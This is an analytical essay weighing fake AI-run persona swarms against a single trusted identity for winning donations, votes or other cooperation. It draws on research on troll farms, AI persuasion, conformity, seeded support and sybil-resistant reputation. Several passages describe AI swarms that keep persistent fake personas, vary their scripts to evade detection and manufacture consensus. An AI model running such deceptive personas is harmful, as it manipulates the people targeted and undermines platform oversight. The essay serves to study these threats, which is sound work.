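# Many Fake Personas or One Trusted Identity: Which Wins More Human Cooperation?

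## What is being compared, and why might AI change the answer?

People who want something from strangers online can pose as a crowd of invented people who seem to agree with one another, or they can build up one name until others rely on it. States, marketing firms and fraudsters have done both. Language models have reopened the question of which works better, because one program can now write as thousands of different people. The question also applies to AI agents themselves, which have no bodies and so must persuade or pay people to do most things outside a computer.

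### Cooperation, reach and belief

Cooperation here means doing something for the actor, such as giving money, taking on a job, granting access to a system, publishing a story or voting. Seeing a post or agreeing with it does not count. *Maps Without Destinations?* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) points out that someone can see a message without processing it, process it without believing it, and believe it without acting on it. The paper argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is the difference between what people did and what they would probably have done without the intervention.

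Few misinformation researchers measure how people behave. *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, a review of 759 experiments published between 2016 and 2022, found that 78% measured belief in the false claim and under 2% measured behaviour. Only one experiment measured offline behaviour, by recording how fast participants tapped keys.

This matters because belief is not a good proxy for action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to UK adults about real petitions and the charities behind them. The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between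 the two effects was 0.05, although 15 points give only a loose estimate. Of eight strategies, filling the conversation with facts was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign, so a researcher who had measured only opinions would have recommended the wrong strategy for getting signatures.

### Operators, personas and trusted identities

An operator is the person, organisation or AI system that decides what a set of accounts is for. A persona is an invented person with a name, a history and a manner, and it can appear through one account or several. A sockpuppet is an account that poses as an independent person while its operator also runs other accounts. An AI instance is one running copy of a model. One instance can write for fifty personas, or take turns with other instances writing as a single persona. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide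 to the number of operators. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) covers Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents, where more than 39,500 accounts posted in seventeen days. Human operators typically configure and oversee those agents, and one operator can have many.

A trusted identity is one lasting name that people are willing to rely on because of its record or standing. The name may be real, pseudonymous or invented, so a persona can become a trusted identity over time. It can also belong to an institution, including a think tank or news site that hides who controls it (a front organisation).

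Suppose a fundraiser wants money for flood relief. She can appear as 1,000 strangers who each say they have given and urge others to give, or as one known organiser who has run three earlier appeals and published the receipts. The operator, the cause and the AI model drafting the messages could be the same in both cases. She could also combine the two, with the organiser as the main account, which is meant to win an audience, and the strangers as amplifier accounts, which like, share and praise it.

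Which approach brings in more depends on three quantities:

*total help ≈ people approached per week × share who help × weeks the identity survives*

Suppose each of the 1,000 strangers reaches 20 people a week and one in 1,000 of those people gives. That makes 20 gifts a week. The organiser reaches 1,000 people a week, but one in 50 gives, which also makes 20. If the platform removes the strangers after ten weeks and the organiser carries on for two years, the strangers get 200 gifts in total and the organiser gets 2,080.

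These numbers are invented, and different ones could easily favour the crowd. The three quantities also affect one another. A visible crowd might make each person likelier to give, extra accounts might shorten the life of all of them, and an organiser's record improves with every honest appeal. The formula also leaves out the cost of running each identity, where AI makes the most obvious difference.

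### What held human operators back

The best-known crowd that people ran by hand belonged to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg that posed as ordinary Americans on social media before and after the 2016 US election. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* describes leaked plans from 2014 under which each worker would keep up six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts, and also post 50 comments a day on news articles. At that rate, 1,000 accounts need about 63 workers. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) puts pay on the agency's US desk at $1,400 to $2,100 a month, so wages alone would come to somewhere between $90,000 and $130,000 a month. (The workload and the pay come from different years, so this is a rough figure.)

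The agency also struggled with language. It hired English teachers, yet most of the comments BuzzFeed saw were barely coherent. Its staff noticed that American readers reacted badly to pro-Russian comments, assuming that the writers were ideologues or were being paid.

Keeping a story consistent also took labour. In RFE/RL's *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All*, the former employee Marat Burkhard describes a quota of 135 comments per 12-hour shift, or about one every five minutes. Staging an argument on a town's web forum took three people. One played a "villain" who criticised the authorities, and two colleagues answered him, one with a picture and the other with a link. Managers checked the work for mistakes, and Burkhard got into trouble for posting a caricature of the wrong Ukrainian president. He earned 45,000 rubles a month, while staff with foreign languages earned 65,000 or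 more and managers up to 80,000.

Language models remove most of the work of writing and nearly all of the work of writing in a foreign language. One model can write for several personas, including ones who oppose each other. It can also keep a persona's story consistent if the operator stores that story and supplies it each time. *Generative propaganda* examines a Russia-linked site before and after it adopted AI tools. After adopting them, the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

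Models also reply much faster than people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and began replying in under a second. The AI was more persuasive, even after the debaters had trained against it, but its advantage over the trained debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. In a further experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

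The known organiser in the flood appeal can use the same speed to answer every donor personally under her own name. Low-effort conversation lets both approaches do more, so it is not by itself a reason to use many personas.

Some limits remain. Participants in the petition experiments were paid to talk to the AI, and the researchers suspect that the main difficulty outside a survey may be getting anyone to engage at all. Even with fluent writing, a new account also still has a recent registration date and no one who remembers dealing with it.

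### The argument for swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, makes the most prominent argument that AI favours many fake personas. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate toward shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

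In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this example shows how cost and slow revision limit such campaigns, though they don't attribute the result entirely to technical shortcomings, since the agency also wanted to spread distrust.

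An AI agent with a memory can stay in a community for months, pick up its slang and build a history with its members, whereas older spam bots would post and move on. One operator can direct thousands of such personas without giving them all the same script, which could make them harder to detect because detection has generally relied on finding accounts that behave too much alike. The agents also adapt by watching how people respond, trying variations and spreading the ones that work, potentially through millions of small tests.

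The result is what the article calls synthetic consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what their peers seem to think, but many voices are better evidence than one only if they are independent. A reader who sees forty accounts in three unrelated forums saying the same thing will tend to count forty opinions, even though one operator may control all the accounts. Computer scientists use the term "Sybil attack" for gaining undue influence in a system through many false identities.

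This argument's claims about production look solid. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT in an operation with invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas and asked it for code to automate logins and interactions across several platforms. The same accounts also used ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which suggests an office with human bosses more than a self-directing swarm.

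There is much less evidence that manufactured agreement changes what people do. Schroeder and colleagues call their pathways to harm conditional. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates entire AI-run campaigns but does not estimate real-world persuasion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), from October, still leaves to future research the conditions under which coordinated fake participation becomes influential. The *Science* article is mainly about opinions and norms. It discusses cooperation only briefly, suggesting that swarms might push people to act or be used to mobilise and suppress voters. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect more convincing fake crowds, but doesn't show whether they would get people to give, work or vote.

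The opposing case is that an operator may lose all 1,000 personas at once. Meta uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. When platforms find such a network, they tend to remove all of it together, in a takedown. How much the operator loses depends on linkage, the degree to which finding one account leads investigators to the others. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, cites a Russia-linked bot farm with 968 accounts on X that the US Justice Department said it had disrupted in July 2024. The accounts that survive may not matter equally, since influence tends to concentrate in a few of them. Schroeder and colleagues themselves expect that if AI-written posts flood people's feeds, both users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification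 badges and existing fame, which would favour the known organiser over the thousand personas.

### The Breakout Scale

To compare real operations, investigators often use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) proposed in *The Breakout Scale*. It ranks an operation by how far its message travels beyond the place where the operators planted it.

| Category | What puts an operation there | Nimmo's example |
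|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, and no spread beyond the first community | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Spread to new communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts, where only its own accounts reacted to the posts |
| Three | Several platforms, with spread on more than one | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the press covered them |
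| Four | Mainstream media report the message | An Iranian operation's false story about the Qatar World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 Democratic National Committee leaks, after which its chair resigned |

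Nimmo chose spread because outsiders can observe it while an operation is still running, which they can't do with changes in sentiment. He says that spread does not necessarily equal impact. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as an advantage that analysts need not measure changes in the targets' behaviour, but a study of cooperation has to measure that behaviour.

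The upper categories do capture some cooperation, such as when a journalist publishes a planted story or a celebrity lends their name to it by repeating it. But some of this help is accidental or comes from critics. British tabloids, for example, gave one IRA persona a large new audience, mostly through coverage that attacked it.

Category Six is the most misleading for this purpose, because a call for violence qualifies whether or not anybody responds. In May 2016 the IRA organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns, which put the operation in the top category, although fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other. The year before, according to Talking Points Memo, an American news site, the agency had used Facebook to invite people to a spot in New York's Times Square for a free hot dog, and watched through public webcams to see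 if they would come. People did come, although there were no hot dogs. That operation would probably rate as Category One, even though it was a clean test of whether strangers would do as an online account asked.

The scale is weakest for operations that never try to spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and quotes Anthropic, which reported in 2025 on an influence-for-hire service that ran fake personas for clients. Anthropic concluded that investigators also need ways to assess operations built on relationships and community membership. The flood-relief organiser could use private messages on one platform to persuade 500 donors to give, and the operation would still be in Category One.

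## Are people more willing to agree or help when more people seem to ask?

The 1,000 strangers in the flood-relief example each persuaded one reader in 1,000 to give. They could persuade more if seeing so many people ask made readers more likely to give, which is one of the main reasons to pose as a crowd. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how the size of a group affects people's responses. Most of their experiments measured agreement, though a few measured donations, signatures and other real behaviour. The experiments used groups far smaller than 1,000.

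### Why several voices might persuade better than one

Conformity means changing one's answer or behaviour to match a group's. People sometimes conform because they treat other people's opinions as evidence. For example, a reader who sees four strangers recommend a charity may infer that it is honest. Psychologists call this informational influence, and marketers call it social proof. People also conform because they want to fit in or fear standing out, which psychologists call normative influence.

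Several people also tend to offer more arguments than one person does. One donor might mention the receipts, and another how quickly the blankets arrived. But a single speaker can make both points, so researchers have to keep the arguments the same to isolate the effect of the number of people. AI reduces this advantage of a crowd, since a model can write as many arguments for one organiser as for 1,000 strangers.

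A fake crowd online probably has to influence people mainly as evidence, because normative pressure should be strongest when the group is present and can see what a person does. That is rarely the case when someone is deciding at home whether to donate. To serve as evidence, the crowd has to look like separate people.

### What the thousandth voice adds

In 1981 the psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a law of social impact in which each extra person adds less than the one before:

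*impact = s × N^t*

Here N is the number of people exerting influence, t is an exponent below 1, and s is a constant that depends on the situation. Impact also rises with the strength of those people (such as their status or expertise) and their immediacy (how close they are). Both multiply the effect of N, so s can represent them.

Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, applied the law to conformity experiments with t = 0.45. If s is 1, the numbers come out like this:

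| Number of voices | Total impact | Added by the last voice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 0.01 |

The 1,000th person in a group adds about a hundredth as much impact as the first. Doubling a group's impact takes nearly five times as many people. A single speaker with about 22 times a stranger's strength would have as much impact as 1,000 strangers.

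Other psychologists have proposed curves that resemble Latané's for small groups but differ greatly from it for large ones. Mullen's formula makes impact proportional to N ÷ (N + 1), on the theory that people feel more conspicuous as the group around them grows. Tanford and Penrod proposed an S-shaped curve, on which the second and third people add more than the first, and beyond some group size adding more people has no further effect. Going from ten voices to 1,000 multiplies impact by about eight under Latané's law but only by about 1.1 under Mullen's formula. None of the conformity experiments that Bond reviewed used a group of more than 16, so they can't show which curve is right, and the bottom row of the table is an extrapolation.

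### Group size in conformity experiments

In the best-known conformity experiments, which Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and they all gave the same wrong answer. Asch concluded that three such people swayed participants as much as any larger group. His reports are a little unreliable on this point. Bond found that one article gives the largest group as 16 people, while a reprint a year later says 10 to 15.

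Bond combined 125 experiments that used Asch's task. Facing a unanimous group raised people's errors by 0.89 standard deviations on average, which is a large effect. The size of the group mattered much less. When people answered aloud in the same room as the group, each extra member added only about 0.06 standard deviations, and groups of three raised errors nearly as much as groups of seven.

Some researchers put participants in separate booths and showed them false reports of how the others had answered, which is closer to reading comments online. When participants in booths also answered privately, each extra group member increased conformity by about 0.09 standard deviations, though this estimate comes from only ten experiments with groups of two to seven. In four experiments where people sat with the group but answered privately, larger groups produced less conformity. Bond suggests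 that people may have become suspicious when so many others gave the same odd answer, or may have resented the pressure and reacted against it.

Judging a charity is harder than judging the length of a line, and Bond expects group size to matter more when people are less sure of the answer. A few experiments asked participants for opinions and showed them the views of people who weren't present, but the results differ for large groups. Latané and Davis tested 1,008 students with groups of up to 12 and found that conformity kept rising with group size, but by smaller amounts. Stang tested 300 students and found more conformity with a group of four than with no group, but no further rise at eight or 12.

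Much of this research is old, and people may have changed. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, found that conformity in American studies of this kind had declined since the 1950s. But when Franzen and Mader closely repeated Asch's experiment in 2023, people still went along with the group, according to FORRT's chapter *Conformity*.

### Do people notice when the voices aren't independent?

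People are sometimes more willing to agree or help when more people seem to ask. The psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found in the 1980s that people think harder about a message when several speakers deliver it, but only if they are told that the speakers are independent or represent different perspectives. Harder thinking presumably helps an operator with good arguments and hurts one with bad arguments. Bond describes a similar result from 1977, when Wilder found that people were less influential if he introduced them as a "discussion group" than if he introduced the same number as unrelated individuals, even though they had formed their opinions before any discussion.

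Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that people can also miss this completely. They ran five online experiments, each with 240 American adults. In the first, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy and then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. Two other groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles cited four different experts in one of these groups and the same expert in the other.

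Reading four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert raised agreement by 15 points compared with reading one. Four articles that all cited the same expert raised it by 13 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants did well when asked to pick out the cited experts from a list, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition. Student essays about a Swedish tax produced similar results, with gains of 12 points in the first condition and 11 in the second. Every favourable essay contained the same six facts, so reading four gave people no more information about the tax than reading one.

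In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether several articles were more believable with separate sources or with one shared source. Half chose separate sources. Among these people, articles with a shared source still raised agreement by 14 points, compared with 20 for articles with separate sources. That difference wasn't significant either, but only about 40 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate tendency to discount the shared source.

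The last experiment was about whether a bear had visited a school. Four articles quoting four different witnesses raised belief by 23 points, but four articles quoting the same witness raised it by only 4. People seem to discount repetition when a claim depends on who saw something, but overlook the repetition when the claim is a matter of judgement.

If readers barely discount four articles that openly share a source, they are unlikely to discount four personas whose connection is hidden. Someone running fake personas can also avoid the discount seen in the bear experiment by having each persona claim to have seen the bear. But the experiments measured only agreement, and the articles seemed to come from four real writers who had each chosen to trust the expert. Readers who learned that one person had invented all four writers might react differently.

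Some evidence suggests that people deciding whether to fund a project consider whether earlier contributors seem independent of its founder. *The Small Predicts Large Effect in Crowdfunding* combines data from real campaigns with five experiments. New projects attracted more contributors when early contributions were mostly small. When early contributions were mostly large, people tended to infer that they came from the founder's friends or relatives, and treated them as weaker evidence of what others thought of the project.

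### Seeded donations and signatures

The best evidence on real behaviour comes from *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014). Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues gave help to randomly chosen people on four websites and watched whether strangers then gave more. The percentages in the table below come from a University College London release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), and the sample sizes come from *Success breeds success up to a point* (2014) by the sociologist Kieran Healy.

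| Site | What the researchers gave | Outcome they measured | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation to 100 of 200 new projects | At least one later donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating to some of 305 new reviews | Review rated "very helpful" two weeks later | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award to some of 521 very active editors | At least one later award | 31% | 40% |
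| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions | At least one later signature | 52% | 66% |

According to Healy, the Kickstarter projects that had received a donation went on to average 2.49 more donations, compared with 1.11 for the others. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* interprets the four experiments as evidence that early success multiplies the later rate of success by a fairly stable factor. Such a multiplier helps most when many people already see the campaign, because doubling the donations to a page with hardly any visitors brings in very little.

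On three of the four sites, the researchers gave a single donation, rating or award, so those experiments compared some support with none. They provide little evidence about whether many supporters work better than one, though the results are often taken as support for faking a crowd. Change.org was the only site where the researchers supplied a dozen supporters, and its result was the weakest. Seeded petitions went on to average 2.32 signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

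The researchers ran a second Kickstarter experiment that varied the number of initial donors. Some projects got nothing, some got 1% of their goal from one donor, and some got 4% from four donors who each gave 1%. Later donations went to 32% of the projects with no initial donor, 74% of those with one and 87% of those with four. The first donor added 42 percentage points and the next three together added 13, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the second increase was due to chance.

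The clearest test of larger numbers is a second petition experiment, which van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) describe in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*. With Change.org's permission, they posted 400 similar petitions about economic inequality and immediately added 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures to each. Sixty real supporters had agreed to lend their names. The researchers then counted the strangers who signed, leaving out anyone who signed more than one of the petitions:

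| Signatures added at the start | Average number of strangers who then signed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 0.81 |

Petitions with more signatures attracted more strangers, and the trend was statistically significant, but it took about 150 added signatures to gain one real one. If that rate held, 1,000 fake signatures would bring in six or seven people. The petitions were unpopular, and van de Rijt and colleagues expect signatures from friends to have a stronger effect than signatures from strangers.

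Large numbers can also help by getting a post promoted, which the petition experiment did not test. Change.org promotes popular petitions on its homepage, but the researchers deliberately kept theirs well below the level needed to get there. A large fake crowd might gain more from promotion than from impressing readers. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), researchers added small numbers of random votes on a social news site. Favourable votes raised posts' final ratings by 11% on average and made a very high rating about 25% more likely. Votes on such sites usually affect how prominently a post appears, so some of this gain may have come from extra exposure. Favourable votes did not raise comments' final ratings, but unfavourable votes cut them by 37%. A few hostile accounts may therefore affect a comment's rating more than a few friendly ones.

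### Does it take several accounts to spread a message?

On Kickstarter, the first supporter mattered most, but an experiment on Twitter suggests that the effect is small with one source and becomes large only once there are several. For *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), students built 39 bots that posed as people living around San Francisco. The bots gained about 25,000 followers in total, many of whom followed more than one bot. In November and December 2014, the bots promoted eight new hashtags, including #getyourflushot and #highfiveastranger, and retweeted one another.

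The researchers compared two explanations of who retweeted. In simple contagion every exposure has the same independent chance of working, so the probability of a retweet after k exposures is:

*1 − (1 − ρ)^k*

where ρ is the chance that one exposure works. If ρ is 1%, five exposures give a probability of 4.9%, whether one bot posted five times or five bots posted once. In complex contagion what counts is the number of different accounts. The probability stays low while that number is small and then climbs quickly near a threshold. Complex contagion fitted the data better.

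The researchers couldn't see which tweets people had read, so they assumed each tweet had a fixed chance of being seen. Complex contagion fitted better at every value they tried, though only slightly when the chance was below 10%. More seriously, they didn't randomly assign users to follow one bot or several. The bots sought out people who follow back anyone who follows them, and those who ended up following five bots may simply retweet a lot. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of the field, calls the increase from multiple sources drastic, but the experiment can't show how much of it the extra sources caused.

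The study also measured an action that takes one click, retweeting #getyourflushot, and didn't count flu shots. The result may differ from Kickstarter's because a new hashtag is pointless until other people use it, which gives people a reason to wait for several others, whereas a project with one backer already looks as though somebody has checked it.

### One AI agent against several

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether a group of AI agents has the same effect as a group of people. They analysed data from 93 participants, who each discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Participants knew the agents were AI. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and used the same ones in every condition, so a single agent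 made all the points that were split among the agents in a group.

When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved participants' opinions 0.51 points toward the agents' side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points away. Five agents did not do significantly better than one. On the topic of self-driving cars, the number of agents made no detectable difference to participants' views. Each condition had about 30 people, so these figures are rough.

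The larger groups did make people feel more pressure. When asked directly, one participant who talked to a single agent reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with four who talked to three agents and six who talked to five. One person who talked to five agents compared them to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Song and colleagues suggest that five agents pushed hard enough to make some people resist.

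But the number of agents had no detectable effect on informational influence, which the researchers measured by asking how far the agents' opinions had affected participants' decisions. About as many people found the arguments convincing from one agent as from five. The researchers attribute this to people thinking of AI agents as running on the same system, so that agreement among several is just repetition. This fits the older findings on independence and suggests that a group of openly AI agents exerts more social pressure than one agent without being more credible. A swarm that passed as human would avoid this problem but would have to keep up the deception. The experiment didn't test such a swarm, and because it measured opinions, it can't show whether several agents would get more people to donate or do a job.

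### How large a crowd is worth having?

For most purposes, a small number of supporters seems to be enough. Having some support rather than none can help a lot, and a few more supporters may help further. After that, each additional supporter seems to add much less, though the number needed will vary. A hashtag, for example, may need more visible users than a charity needs donors. None of these experiments exposed one person to hundreds of supporters, so a very large crowd could still have some effect that small ones don't.

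An operator with 1,000 personas would therefore do better to spread them across many audiences. Under Latané's law with t = 0.45, 250 groups of four, each talking to a different audience, would have about 21 times the total impact of all 1,000 talking to one audience of the same size. Of the three quantities that decide how much help an identity brings in, the extra accounts would mostly raise the number of people approached and would do little to raise the share who help.

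This weakens the case for using a fake crowd to persuade people, because the known organiser can get most of the same benefit honestly. She needs a handful of real donors willing to give first and let her tell others they gave. They can describe what they saw for themselves, and because they are separate people, nobody can later expose them as one person.

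## How much is an established identity worth, and can a crowd of new accounts copy it?

The known organiser asks for money under a name that donors can look up, while the 1,000 strangers have no history to check. If donors care about that, she will persuade a larger share of the people she approaches. Some of the best evidence on the value of a track record comes from online auctions, where buyers usually pay before the seller ships and so have to decide whether to trust a stranger.

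### One dealer under eight names

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran the first randomised field experiment on an internet reputation system. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay under a name with a score above 2,000. The score was the number of different users who had left positive feedback minus the number who had left negative feedback. Swanson also opened seven new accounts with no feedback, each with its own page layout and email address so that bidders wouldn't notice the connection. He prepared 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his established name and which under a new one. The two lots had the same starting price and went on sale two weeks apart. Two pairs were dropped because their starting prices didn't match, leaving 198.

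The established name sold 124 of its lots (63%) and the new names sold 111 (56%). Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. This difference was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test, and the 95% range runs from about −1% to 19%. Many lots sold at exactly the starting price, so those prices are poor evidence of the most that buyers would have paid. When the researchers treated those sales as incomplete information, the estimated premium rose to about 19%.

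Either figure is small for a record of 2,000 satisfied customers. An operator with only new accounts could have sold as many lots as the established account by listing about 12% more.

A good name might be worth far more when buyers stand to lose more than a $15 batch of postcards, but the evidence is mixed. Resnick and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies, most of them of more expensive goods. In one, golf club sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned about $46 more per sale than sellers with none, over 10% of the average price. But a study of electric guitars, which sold for $1,621 on average, found no effect from positive feedback. Nearly all of these studies compared different sellers, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of a seller's record from that of better photographs or quicker replies.

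Some of the premium may also have come from Swanson's old customers. People who had previously left him feedback accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots sold under his established name and 11% of the bidding on lots sold under the new names. This makes it harder to measure the value of the score alone. It matters less for comparing one identity with many, because returning customers are one of the advantages an established identity has over a new one.

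The new names received between 5 and 17 positive comments each during the twelve weeks, with no detectable improvement in sales. Bad feedback did no detectable harm either. In a second experiment, the researchers had fictitious buyers leave one or two complaints about some of the new names. Under those names, 14 of 35 lots then sold, compared with 16 of 35 under new names without complaints. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score that eBay displayed beside each lot and never opened the comments. If so, buyers responded mainly to the displayed score, and a seller who could fake it would benefit.

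### What a follower count changed

*Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016) tested the effect of fake follower counts in an experiment on 242 white men who had aimed an anti-Black slur at another Twitter user. Accounts that Munger controlled replied to 191 of them with a reminder that such language hurts real people, and the other 51 got no reply. Each account had a cartoon picture and a name that suggested either a white man or a Black man. Each had either 0 to 10 followers or 500 to 550.

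Only the white accounts with many followers had a statistically detectable effect. In the first week, the men they rebuked cut their use of the slur by 0.26 a day more than the men who got no reply. The difference shrank to 0.11 a day when averaged over a month, and after two months it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Munger had bought the followers, and they were obviously fake. The accounts' own histories were also thin, mostly small talk, retweeted news and rebukes to other people. Only three of the 242 men accused an account of being a bot. Some of the men may never have clicked through to see the follower count, so it may have had a larger effect on those who did than the experiment measured.

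Each group had only about 50 men, and Munger mainly compared each group with the men who got no reply, so it is less certain that a high follower count worked better than a low one. The effect also appeared only among men who gave no name or photograph on their own profiles. Munger didn't test having the 500 fake accounts send rebukes themselves. Still, a cheap imitation of status on a single account helped change the men's behaviour. But the men didn't have to trust that account with anything, and someone sending it money would have more reason to check whether its status was real.

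### Why newcomers have to pay dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why people should be wary of new names even when most newcomers are honest. In its model, many players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a renamed cheat from a real newcomer.

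If players couldn't change names, they could all keep cooperating by punishing anyone who had cheated in the previous round. When they can change names freely, a player can cheat, collect the extra point and come back with a clean record. To deter this, players who start again as newcomers must lose at least a point on average. Established players can cause that loss by sometimes cheating newcomers, who have to put up with it. Being cheated turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, a difference of 2 points, so established players need to cheat roughly half of the newcomers they meet.

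Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Players could instead trust newcomers and threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anybody cheats, but then a single mistake would end all cooperation. The paper proves that in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than dues. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, the average score falls only from 1 point a round to about 0.95, and honest newcomers bear most of that loss.

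Real communities impose dues on newcomers in several ways. Friedman and Resnick mention a forum for trading cards from the game Magic, where the person without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other trader would reciprocate. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, which is consistent with the 8% discount on Swanson's sales under new names.

The model gives each player one name at a time, so it doesn't directly cover someone who runs many at once. But each new name starts as a newcomer, so an operator who wants people to trust *n* of them should have to pay the dues *n* times. Suppose that new sellers give up $1.20 on each of their first 100 sales (the 100 is invented). An operator who makes 100,000 sales would give up $120 under one name, or $120,000 if the sales were spread evenly over 1,000 names.

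An operator can avoid most of this cost by asking only for things people give to strangers, such as a click or a small purchase. A fraudster can also accept the dues if one successful fraud brings in more than the dues cost. Some systems pay each new identity to join, so the operator profits from creating more accounts.

Charging an entry fee for each name wouldn't necessarily stop a rich operator. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average and earn about 10 points in total, but a given fee hurts some wealthy players only a hundredth as much as it hurts the others. A fee that deterred the wealthy from cheating and then re-registering would have to be worth more than 100 points to the others, who would never join. Language models create a similar gap when newcomers must earn trust through effort, because a model can supply months of friendly conversation with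 very little effort. A community could still ask newcomers for money, or ask them to send their goods first.

Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary give each person at most one permanent pseudonym in each community. The intermediary would sign each pseudonym using a cryptographic method that prevents it from learning whose pseudonym it is signing. Members would cooperate with these pseudonyms and distrust all other names. An operator could then hold only one trusted name per community, unless other people handed over theirs.

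### Can puppets vouch for one another?

An operator might try to avoid the slow process of earning trust by having sockpuppets recommend one another. A group of 1,000 sockpuppets can produce 999,000 recommendations if each recommends the other 999. How much this helps depends on how a site or person turns recommendations into trust.

Computer scientists call a reputation measure sybilproof if nobody can gain by adding false identities. A measure is symmetric if relabelling the accounts doesn't change the scores (Traupman), which means that only the pattern of recommendations matters. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation measure is sybilproof, but that some asymmetric ones are (summarised in Prost, 2026, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*).

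Symmetric measures fail because an operator can copy the pattern of recommendations among real accounts. Suppose a site has 200 real accounts, and an operator adds 200 puppets that recommend one another in exactly the same pattern. A symmetric measure can't distinguish the real half from the copy, so it gives the puppet in the top seller's position the same score as the top seller.

Asymmetric measures avoid this by starting from a particular account already known to be real. Suppose Maria wants to know whom to trust with a donation. She trusts some friends, they trust other people, and so on, which makes a network of links leading out from Maria. Each link has a capacity, which is the most trust that can pass along it. The trust that reaches any account is the largest flow the network can carry from Maria to that account, a measure called maximum flow, or max-flow.

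Now suppose that the 1,000 puppets recommend one another with links of unlimited capacity, but only three honest people have recommended any of them, and each of those three links has a capacity of 1. All trust that reaches the puppets from Maria has to cross those links, so:

*trust reaching the whole group ≤ 1 + 1 + 1 = 3*

The 999,000 recommendations among the puppets add nothing, because they only pass around trust the group has already received. If the puppets share that trust equally, each gets 0.003. Adding 9,000 more puppets leaves the group's limit at 3, but persuading one more honest person to recommend a puppet raises it to 4. A real organiser whom 50 honest donors recommend could receive up to 50, if Maria's own links can carry that much.

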